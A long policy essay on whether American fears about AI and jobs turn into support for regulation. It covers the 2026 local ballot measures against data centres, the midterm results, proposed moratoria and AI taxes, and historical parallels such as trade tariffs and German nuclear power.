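Dislike of the companies that make AI may also lead people to say that it will destroy jobs. Only 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested part of this idea with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and China. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it needs regulation. Neither trust in technology firms nor occupation was significantly associated with that view. Dislike of the companies could still have affected how risky people thought AI was. But if dislike were the main influence, trust should have predicted support for regulation at least weakly.

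Half of British parents with children under 30 were worried about AI's effect on their child's career, compared with 38% of workers who feared for their own jobs. Concern for children could also help explain the views of older Americans. In Annenberg's surveys, 73% of those aged 65 and over were not working, yet half of the age group expected AI to harm employment. A retired father who fears for his daughter's first job is not thinking about his own finances, and may not be thinking about the country's, but interviewers will still record him as pessimistic about the economy. Unemployment benefit may do less to satisfy him, because he wants her to have a career.

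### No study has yet compared the two fears directly

Whatever produces the gap, it cannot show which of the two beliefs affects what people want from government. For that, researchers need both beliefs in one model of support for a policy:

support for limits on AI = constant + b × fear for the country + c × fear for one's own job + party, age and other differences

Suppose 20% of people with neither fear want strict limits, compared with 50% of those who fear only for the country and 25% of those who fear only for their own job. Then b is 30 points, c is 5, and judgement is mainly sociotropic. If the 50% and 25% were swapped, judgement would be mainly pocketbook. In either case, a poll could find that 70% of people fear for the country and 30% fear for their own job.

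None of the studies discussed here has fitted such a model. Lundgren and Tallberg come closest. They found that people who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, as did people who expected AI to affect them personally. But they examined these two attitudes separately, and their measure of risk covers much more than jobs. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, a fictitious politician raised demand for intervention without raising people's fear for their own jobs. They changed only one of the beliefs and did not compare the two.

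The Annenberg panel has most of the data a researcher would need, because the same people answered questions about both fears, about regulation and about data centres. Annenberg has published averages by age, which allow only a crude comparison. The table shows the summer figures, except for fear about one's own job, which comes from the spring and covers only people in work.

| Age | Expect AI to harm employment | Worried about own job | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Oppose new data centres in their area |
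|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 69% | 33% | 74% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 57% | 48% | 64% | 60% |
| 50–64 | 60% | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| 65 and over | 50% | 30% | 70% | 57% |

People aged 30 to 49 worry most about their own jobs but are the least likely to want more regulation. The under-30s are the gloomiest about employment in general and the most restrictive on both policies, although only a third of those in work fear for their own jobs. This fits sociotropic judgement, but the views of the oldest group do not. Its members are the least gloomy about employment, yet they are more likely than the middle-aged to want more regulation. Age groups also differ in more than their fears about jobs. For example, two-thirds of the under-30s expected AI to harm the environment, compared with about a third of the over-65s, which could explain the younger group's opposition to data centres even if jobs played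 no part.

Between the two rounds of interviews, opposition to new data centres rose from 49% to 61%. The increase was just as large among the 1,241 people who took part in both, so a change in the sample did not cause it. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The centre asked about employment only once, so fear for the country's jobs may have grown without being measured. Electricity bills are another possible cause. In the spring, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, as many as expected it to harm the economy. A forecaster who tracked only people's general view of AI's effect on the country would have missed this 12-point rise in demand for a concrete restriction on AI.

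## What voters did in 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress and thousands of state and local officials. In 41 local contests they also voted on data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. It was the first large election in which people could act on their views of AI instead of describing them to a pollster. Opponents of data centres won almost every local vote, and Democrats, who had campaigned harder against data centres, won both houses of Congress. But very few voters said AI had decided their vote.

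### Forty-one local votes

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reported the results for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centres. Opponents of data centres had also won all six local votes earlier in the year.

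The 27 successful measures included five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and 11 of these 17 bans were in Ohio. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). That limit allows small facilities but rules out the large ones that AI companies need most. Three measures in Maine paused construction for six months. Nine of the 40 results were advisory, so officials may ignore them. At least one of the measures counted was only loosely about AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by four survey researchers, lists among them a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage system.

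Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a measure requiring the city to get their approval for any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. It won 62.82% of the vote, as Schulz reported in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (2026). A plan for a data centre there had already collapsed, and the rule would also apply to a car factory. Business groups argued that it would deter investors from land that already needs $30 million of environmental clean-up. A campaigner for the measure told Schulz that residents wanted a say because the city had been slow to respond to their concerns.

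Two advisory votes in Illinois were more direct. Joliet asked whether its council should approve data centres to power AI, and nearly 80% said no. In Bloomington, 77.5% supported a moratorium on "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports these results and those of four townships near St Louis, where at least 74% voted against data centres.

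Places that hold such votes are not typical. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens' initiatives started more than half of the measures, and people are most likely to collect signatures where a project is unpopular. Still, the overall result was close to what national polls would suggest. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Excluding the undecided, 77% were opposed (72 ÷ 93). The exact match must be partly luck, but people voted much as they had told pollsters they would. In the three-country experiment, by contrast, few of the people who said they would sign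 a petition did so.

### How much AI weighed in the choice of candidates

A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes. But when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports both findings.

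Other polls put the importance of AI from 3% to more than half. The low figure comes from an NBC News poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the high figure comes from CBS News exit poll results in De Pinto's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

| Poll | What the pollsters asked | Answer for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1%, the lowest of the options |
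| NBC News, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | How important is data centre construction to your vote for Congress? | 30% extremely important |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Which issues are among the most important in your vote? | 35% |
| CBS News exit polls | How much of a factor were data centres? | Major factor for over half |

In AP-NORC's survey of 1,119 adults, the economy came first at 85%, followed by the cost of living at 84%, health care at 69% and the war with Iran at 64%, with AI well behind.

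The low figures come from questions that make people choose one issue, and the high figures from questions that let them name several. If 55 of 100 voters consider data centres a major factor, but 53 of those 55 care more about prices, the first kind of question will produce 2% and the second 55%, and both figures will be correct. The high figures are probably somewhat inflated, because it is easy to call an issue important when an interviewer brings it up. The low ones leave out people for whom AI was a second or third reason to choose a candidate.

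This also explains how voters could reject data centres so heavily while hardly thinking about AI when they chose a senator. Suppose a Republican in Ohio opposes a data centre near her home, and gives immigration a weight of 5, taxes 3 and data centres 2. If she agrees with the Republican candidate on immigration and taxes and with the Democrat on data centres, the Republican wins her vote by 8 to 2. A local ballot measure covers only data centres, so she votes for the ban. If most voters in a town were like her, the town would ban data centres and vote for a senator who wants more of them.

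The exit polls suggest that many voters did something like this. Most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, according to De Pinto, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the webinar with Buchanan, said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in their votes on the local measures. The margins alone also imply Republican opposition. If a town is split evenly between the parties and 77% of its voters reject data centres, at least 54% of Republicans must have voted against them, even if every Democrat did.

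An issue that voters care little about can still decide the vote of someone torn between two candidates, but only if the candidates differ on it. Pennsylvania's candidates for governor hardly differed on data centres. The Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had promoted them in 2025, but in August 2026 he announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the country. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, promised a statewide moratorium, as Garekar reported in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (2026). Shapiro won. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, also grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and lost. Republican candidates in several states were narrowing the gap between the parties on data centres, which gave voters less reason to choose a candidate based on the issue.

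### Candidates and money

Democrats would probably have won Congress even if AI had not been an issue. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war with Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic win, but adds that few people predicted its size. Two polls that autumn put Donald Trump's approval at 32% and 36%. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that had helped him win in 2024 hurt his party this time, which fits ordinary economic voting.

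It is harder to say whether data centres added to the Democrats' margin, because the candidates who campaigned on the issue also ran against an unpopular president in a year of high prices. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had tough positions on data centres in their platforms. The new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet, and the state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption that may cost Texas $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his successful campaign against Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers".

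Some commentators go further and treat the issue as a cause of the result. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. That number means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If 85% were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote.

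The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo also suggest that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centres are related. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. De Pinto adds that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. But that would be true even if the issue had changed no votes, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centres. If the electorate were 35% Democrats, 35% Republicans and 30% independents, everyone in a party voted for it, and independents split evenly, the August figures would mean that about 65% of voters opposed data centres and 56% of those opponents voted Democratic.

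An exit poll by Climate Power, an advocacy group, found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground states, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Democrats had a similar lead, 20 points, when KFF, a health research organisation, asked in September which party people trusted on health care costs. They have long had an advantage on health care, so a similar lead on a new issue is notable. But voters who had already decided to vote Democratic would probably prefer the party on most issues. Kinder and Kiewiet found the same problem with opinions about economic competence in the 1970s.

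The evidence on campaign money is also ambiguous. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, judges that pro-AI super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections, struggled to turn their money into victories. One of the largest recipients of AI money, the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, received $4.5 million and lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". But any group that backed endangered Republicans would have done poorly, and a network that gives to both parties will also have backed some winners.

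Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek. Reason reports an analysis that found that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Campaigns may also have used the message more in districts that were difficult to win. Under either explanation, the advertisements need not have backfired, but there is no sign that they won many votes.

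Researchers could measure the effect on candidates by testing whether Republicans lost more ground in precincts close to a planned data centre than in similar precincts without one. Like the studies of Chinese imports, this comparison would show only the local part of the effect.

For now, the results support at most the claim that AI was one of many grievances. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the winning coalition as united against Trump but divided over which issues matter most, so its voters gave the new majority no single instruction on AI.

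### What opposition to data centres measures

A vote against a data centre may have little to do with fear for the national economy. The voter may be worried about her own electricity bills, or about noise and water shortages in her neighbourhood. A forecast based on sociotropic judgement depends on national concerns, such as job losses and the power of technology companies.

Asked in the August survey to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned harm to the environment and 15% mentioned effects on their quality of life, such as noise. These answers are better evidence than the reasons in Quinnipiac University's March poll, where respondents picked from a list. In Monterey Park, California, which voted for a ban in June, residents said the planned building would bring noise and air pollution and raise electricity rates, according to Governing. Reason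 describes higher electricity prices as voters' main concern. In Joliet, developers are in court over $587 million in advance payments meant to keep the project's costs off other customers' bills.

Wider worries about AI appear mostly in the accounts of people who worked on the campaigns. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" buildings in which "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on people. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard young union members worry that AI would end careers they were just beginning. He thought voters in general were angry because the world seemed to be slipping out of their control. Persily believes such anxieties affected how people saw data centres. These impressions from a few well-placed observers do not show how many voters felt the same way.

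Candidates encouraged voters to connect the two kinds of worry. In north-eastern Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement saying that big companies had "taken what they wanted" from the region before and that data centres were now doing the same. Garekar writes that she was linking national fears about jobs and automation to local ones about bills. Parts of the state had lost their steel, clothing and furniture industries, and unemployment in some places had reached almost 20%. Newsweek lists her opponent, Rob Bresnahan, among the defeated incumbents. This was one race in a bad year for Republicans, but it shows how a politician can give people with different complaints a common target.

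Some of the anger was about how officials had behaved, rather than household finances or national jobs. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed that the same people were closing their schools and giving billions to data centres. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for openness about such projects, told Schulz that people were tired of learning about data centres long after decisions had been made. The Janesville measure fits this explanation well, since it gives residents a vote and does not ban anything. So does an April vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle is building a $15 billion campus. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require their approval before the city creates large tax districts to finance development, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

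A ban on data centres in Piqua, Ohio, fully protects the town from their noise but hardly protects a clerk there from AI, because the company can build in another county and her employer can still buy the software. Someone who votes for the ban out of fear for the nation's jobs is therefore mainly expressing an opinion. People do vote for that reason, as the support for tariffs that brought no jobs suggests. But the people with the most to gain from a ban are those who would live next to the building.

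Beliefs about AI's effect on the country might still influence the vote by removing a reason to accept a local data centre. Suppose a resident expects a data centre to harm her town by 3 points, on some scale, through noise and higher bills. If she thinks AI benefits the country by 5 points, she may accept the building. If she thinks AI is destroying jobs, she sees no benefit to weigh against the harm, and votes no. She would truthfully tell a pollster that she was worried about noise, even though her opinion of AI had decided her vote. One of Buchanan's participants reasoned in a similar way. When told that data centres support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, the participant replied that those already worked well enough, so there was no need for more data centres.

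If many people think this way, opposition to data centres will grow as fear for the country's jobs grows, even if the buildings become quieter and use less water. If people mostly care about the bills, opposition could fade once developers pay their own way. Brown promised Ohioans that developers would do so, and his proposal would let construction continue.

Pollsters could test whether people oppose data centres because of their local effects by describing the same data centre to two random groups and telling only one group that the owner will pay for all the electricity, water and soundproofing. Any opposition remaining in that group would have to come from something else, such as distrust of the company or dislike of AI. Pollsters could also ask both groups whether they would oppose the same data centre in another state, where it would not affect their water or sleep.

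## How opposition becomes lasting policy, and what that means for frontier AI

The November votes restricted data centres in a few dozen towns, but developers can usually build in another town. Opposition will slow frontier AI only if it leads to policies that bind whole states or countries and outlast the officials who adopt them. American trade policy took most of two decades to go through that process after the China shock.

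### From open trade to tariffs

China joined the World Trade Organization, which sets the rules for most international trade, in December 2001. In preparation, Congress had voted a year earlier, with support from both parties, to make the low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. The United States lost about a third of its factory jobs between 2000 and 2010, but the policy did not change direction until 2017.

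Politicians noticed the anger long before that. In a debate in Ohio in February 2008, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton both threatened to leave NAFTA unless Canada and Mexico renegotiated it. Obama dropped the idea once he was president, and his best-known measure against Chinese imports was a three-year tariff on tyres. The House passed a bill in 2010 to penalise countries that hold down their currencies, and the Senate passed a similar one in 2011, but neither became law. In 2015 Congress even made it easier for Obama to conclude the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with eleven other countries.

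In the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both attacked the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and Clinton, who had supported it as secretary of state, came out against it. Trump withdrew three days after taking office. The withdrawal was the first big policy to come out of the China shock, even though China was not a member of the agreement. The public had not demanded it either. In February 2016, Gallup found that 58% of Americans saw foreign trade mainly as an opportunity and 34% mainly as a threat. The withdrawal required only a minority concentrated in the right states and a candidate willing to speak for that minority.

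The table shows the duties that the United States collected as a share of the value of all the goods it imported.

| Year | What happened | Average tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | China joins the World Trade Organization | 1.6% |
| 2017 | Trump withdraws from the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 1.4% |
| 2019 | Tariffs on steel, aluminium and most Chinese goods, begun in 2018, are in force | 2.8% |
| 2024 | Joe Biden's last full year in office | 2.4% |
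| Late 2025 | Trump has raised tariffs on nearly every country | About 10% |

Biden had criticised the 2018 tariffs as a candidate, but he kept nearly all of those on China and in 2024 raised the one on Chinese electric cars to 100%. By then the tariffs had brought hardly any jobs to the places they protected, but they had defenders, such as steelmakers and their unions, and a president who removed them would have looked soft on China.

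Trump could act quickly because trade laws from 1962 and 1974 let a president impose some tariffs without a vote in Congress. He based most of his 2025 tariffs on an emergency powers law instead, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not authorise them. He replaced some of them with a temporary tariff under another law. The older tariffs on China, which had a firmer legal basis, remained in force after the ruling.

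If AI followed the same course, today's opposition would produce little national policy until the 2030s. Policy will probably come sooner, because candidates have taken up the issue earlier. In October, *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) already described data centres as an issue for the next presidential race, only a few years into the building boom. Trade policy also suggests that forecasters should watch what a president or governor can do alone, since Trump acted on trade after Congress had failed to do so for a decade.

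### Machine breakers and nuclear reactors

Opposition to a technology can also fail quickly. In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines, which had taken away their main winter work, and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". In *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements to identify which parishes had the machines. They found that riots were more likely in parishes with more machines, and that this link was weaker where labourers could find other work nearby.

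The government answered with soldiers and special courts. Hobsbawm and Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), counted 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19, and nearly 500 people transported to Australia. Few labourers could vote, so no politician needed their support, and Parliament passed no limit on the machines. The protest still had some success. Hobsbawm and Rudé thought that many farmers were slow to bring the machines back, though they delayed out of fear and not because a law required it.

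Opponents of nuclear power in West Germany had votes and eventually a party. In 1975 farmers and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, which was never built. Activists from the movement helped found the Greens in 1980. The party entered the national government in 1998, and a 2002 law set an end date for every reactor. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan a few months later, parliament voted 513 to 79 in June 2011 to close all of them by 2022. Nuclear power supplied about 22% of Germany's electricity in 2010 and has supplied none since the last three reactors shut in April 2023.

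The German movement needed 36 years to get from Wyhl to that vote, and it won because a party kept pressing the issue until an accident made it urgent. The reactors were closed despite the money already spent on them, but that spending made closing them more expensive, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion. Other countries kept nuclear power, and France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it.

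Like reactors, data centres are large, stay in one place and need official permission. But with reactors, people mainly feared an accident, whereas those worried about the national economy fear a gradual loss of jobs, which may never produce a single event like Fukushima. Lundgren and Tallberg also compare AI with nuclear energy, and note that views on nuclear regulation have responded strongly to prominent events. If the comparison holds, an accident involving AI could do more to bring about restrictions than a slow rise in unemployment.

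### Permits and power for data centres

Opponents have made the most progress on permits. On 14 July 2026 Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, signed an executive order pausing state permits for new large data centres for up to a year while regulators write rules on their use of power and water. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that the order covers projects needing more than 50 megawatts, and that New York was the first state to impose such a pause. The order affects $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

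New York's data centre moratorium probably has little effect on frontier AI. According to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), the state had not attracted the biggest data centres, and the pause expires unless somebody extends it. State legislators want stricter rules. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that a bill containing them was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December, though she can veto it.

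Maine's legislature approved its own moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it because it would have stopped a project in a town that had lost its mill. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced restrictions, but towns and counties still impose most of the limits in force.

A national moratorium would matter far more. Sanders introduced a bill for one in the Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed in the House in June. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. No construction could "commence or proceed", so work on half-finished buildings would stop too, and owners could not upgrade existing ones. The halt would last until Congress expressly ended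 it and passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth and let communities reject a data centre.

These conditions make the bill the most direct attempt yet to turn fear for jobs into limits on frontier AI. Someone who cared only about noise and electricity costs would have no reason to ask for a law against job displacement.

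In March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. It has gained support since the election. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) lists Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that sets the terms of House debates, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to lead a spending subcommittee, among the bill's backers. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium. But 41 senators can block most bills, and Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

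The Senate could not agree on even a milder measure. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026) describes a bill by the Republican senator Jon Husted that would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and equipment their data centres need. Opponents blocked it, though Trump said he would have signed it. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in the article, distinguishes people who want developers to cover their own costs from people who want to stop them building. The first group is much larger in Congress, and its bills would make computing somewhat more expensive without limiting how much companies can build.

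Even a national halt to construction would take time to affect training. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, uses 30 for training and 70 for serving customers, and had planned to double everything each year. If it can't build, it can still double training to 60 units by taking 30 of the 70 that serve customers, a cut of over 40%. The next doubling would need 120 units, more than the company has. So the halt would reduce service to customers in the first year and limit training from the second, unless the company builds abroad or finds ways to train with less computing power.

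### Taxes on computing and automation

Congress has passed none of the many AI tax proposals before it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, AI companies and employers who automate. One of the best known is a tax on tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads or writes and that companies usually charge by. In August, three House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, introduced a bill that would use a token tax to pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure and care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In September, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that taxes on technology firms would pay for (Roll Call, 2026, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*).

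These taxes can get further politically than a ban. In an October survey that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. But the taxes face opposition from a well-organised industry that has benefited from the tax code. Five companies that profit from AI, including Microsoft and Nvidia, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax.

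Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes on the politics of AI, argued against a token tax in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. If two 100-person firms each spend $1 million a year on tokens, a 10% token tax costs each of them $100,000, even if one keeps all its staff and the other lays off half. Leicht prefers a higher corporate income tax, which falls on profits wherever in the economy they arise.

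A token tax would mostly fall on everyday use, because companies sell tokens to customers. It would slow training only by reducing the revenue and investment that fund it. Taxes on chips or on data centres' electricity would raise the cost of training directly, though a company that expects large profits from a better model will often pay them.

A tax on profits could protect frontier AI. At the federal rate of 21%, an extra $10 billion of taxable profit brings the Treasury $2.1 billion. If that money paid for child care or unemployment benefits, the people who received it would lose out when the industry shrank, and so would the politicians who took credit for it. Leicht opposes giving the government shares in the AI developers because it would then want those particular companies to win. But the same interest would also make a government slow to ban their work.

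A ban creates the opposite interests. People living near the site of a blocked data centre, and workers whom a rule protects from being replaced by software, benefit for as long as the restriction lasts and will resist its repeal, much as steelworkers defend steel tariffs. A tax on layoffs equal to two years' pay would act more like a ban than like a tax on profits, because its purpose would be to prevent layoffs. The effects of a politician's promised "AI tax" would therefore depend on the rate and on what is taxed.

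Lawmakers can also compensate workers without taxing AI. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill in October to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Voters who fear for their children's careers may want more, but such a law would give the governing party a response to the first wave of job losses.

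### Limits on deployment and layoffs

Rules on where employers may use AI address the fear for jobs most directly, but few exist so far. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. California's legislature passed a bill that year to stop employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In Congress, Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner have proposed making large employers report layoffs caused by AI, which would make it clearer which layoffs AI caused but would not prevent them.

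Leicht expects professions to compete for legal protection, starting with those with strong lobbies, such as lawyers and accountants. He doubts the protection will last. A law can reserve legal advice for human lawyers, but the state would also have to stop chatbots from giving advice under another name, and then stop people from running open models, which anyone can download and modify. Firms that obeyed the rules would face cheaper competitors.

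Employers can block such rules in state legislatures, and governors can veto them, as in California. Mass unemployment would make both harder to do. Leicht thinks that 10% unemployment would lead to a pause on deployment, because people would be alarmed to find AI everywhere, but not necessarily to a pause on development. A company could then have its own researchers use its models to build better ones. The public would get most of what it wanted, and frontier AI would keep advancing, though with less revenue from customers.

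### Licences and a halt to training

Very few laws regulate AI training itself. California and New York passed laws in September and December 2025, respectively, that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a company to get permission before training a model.

The federal government has gone further on AI than the Trump administration had intended. Leicht told ChinaTalk that fear of AI-assisted hacking, after Anthropic's model Mythos, led the government to set up a system based on an executive order and on how companies interpret it. He thinks the system focuses too narrowly on hacking. Fear for jobs played no part in creating it, but it shows that even a president who had promised to leave the industry alone can act quickly after a scare.

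In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a broader plan as a draft House bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer groups objected to the suspension, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Audits would probably delay a release by weeks, whereas a licence could stop it. The Sanders bill is the main proposal for anything like a licence, and it would apply before release, so a company could still train a model and use it internally.

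A halt to training faces a different obstacle, which is that its potential supporters want different things. Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025) describes safety advocates' choice between allying with threatened workers and keeping their distance. Some advocates had already sought the actors' union's support for a California safety bill. An alliance would give them votes, but people worried about jobs may be satisfied if AI stops spreading through offices, while people worried about losing control of the technology care most about what happens inside the laboratories. A bill that satisfied the first group might therefore do nothing for the second.

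### What protects frontier development

Rivalry with China helped make tariffs permanent, but it works against restrictions on AI. Companies and their supporters already argue that blocking data centres gives ground to China. Leicht argues more carefully that the United States leads in frontier AI partly because it has better access to advanced chips, so a pause would give China time to build up its own chip industry. A fair treaty would have to limit that industry too, and inspectors could hardly verify such a limit. Public opinion is also of little help to a treaty. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people generally preferred international regulation of AI to national rules, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. The Sanders bill cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as saying they would support a pause or a slowdown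 if others joined, but that condition is hard to meet.

The money already committed also protects the industry. Leicht believes no government will pass a law that crashes the stock market while it is in power. Investors seem to take the political risk seriously. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, although the election may not explain the whole fall. Losses like that give politicians a reason to hesitate, because many voters' pensions depend on those shares. The protection disappears if the market falls first for other reasons, because a ban would then destroy less wealth.

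States compete for investment too. Many exempt data centres from sales tax, and a pause in New York makes a site in another state more valuable. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, wanted to let local governments strike their own deals. This competition has weakened now that voters in both parties punish politicians for the construction itself, but a few willing states with enough electricity could host a great deal of construction.

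Federal efforts to override state law have so far achieved less than the industry hoped. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to override state laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every such move since then (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). Trump's order also told officials drafting a federal standard to leave most state rules on data centres alone. An override could therefore protect the companies from state safety laws without affecting the data centre permits that voters care most about.

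Finally, companies can move the work abroad. Leicht mentions Australia, which could host several gigawatts of data centres fairly quickly, and thinks allied countries would welcome the investment if they got reliable access to the best models in return. To prevent this, the Sanders bill would prohibit exports of AI chips and computers to any country without comparable laws, so an American company could not simply ship its equipment to Australia. Without that clause, a construction ban at home would mostly change where frontier models are trained. But the clause would also hurt American chipmakers, who would then join the opposition to the bill.

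### Resistance that grows with speed

Leicht calls very fast AI progress "homeostatic", or self-regulating, in the summary of an April 2025 essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. Greater speed strains the organisations that have to adapt, forces harder choices about how to use computing power, and provokes a backlash in society. He had argued in a February 2025 essay that job losses would come to dominate AI policy, because everyone understands them and politicians know how to campaign on them. Governments might not need new laws to respond, since they could withdraw the fast permits and other help they now give the industry.

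Events in 2026 fit part of this. Towns voted against data centres, and New York stopped issuing permits for them, during the industry's fastest building boom. But politicians acted before AI had caused large job losses, so the speed of construction probably mattered more than the speed of progress in the models.

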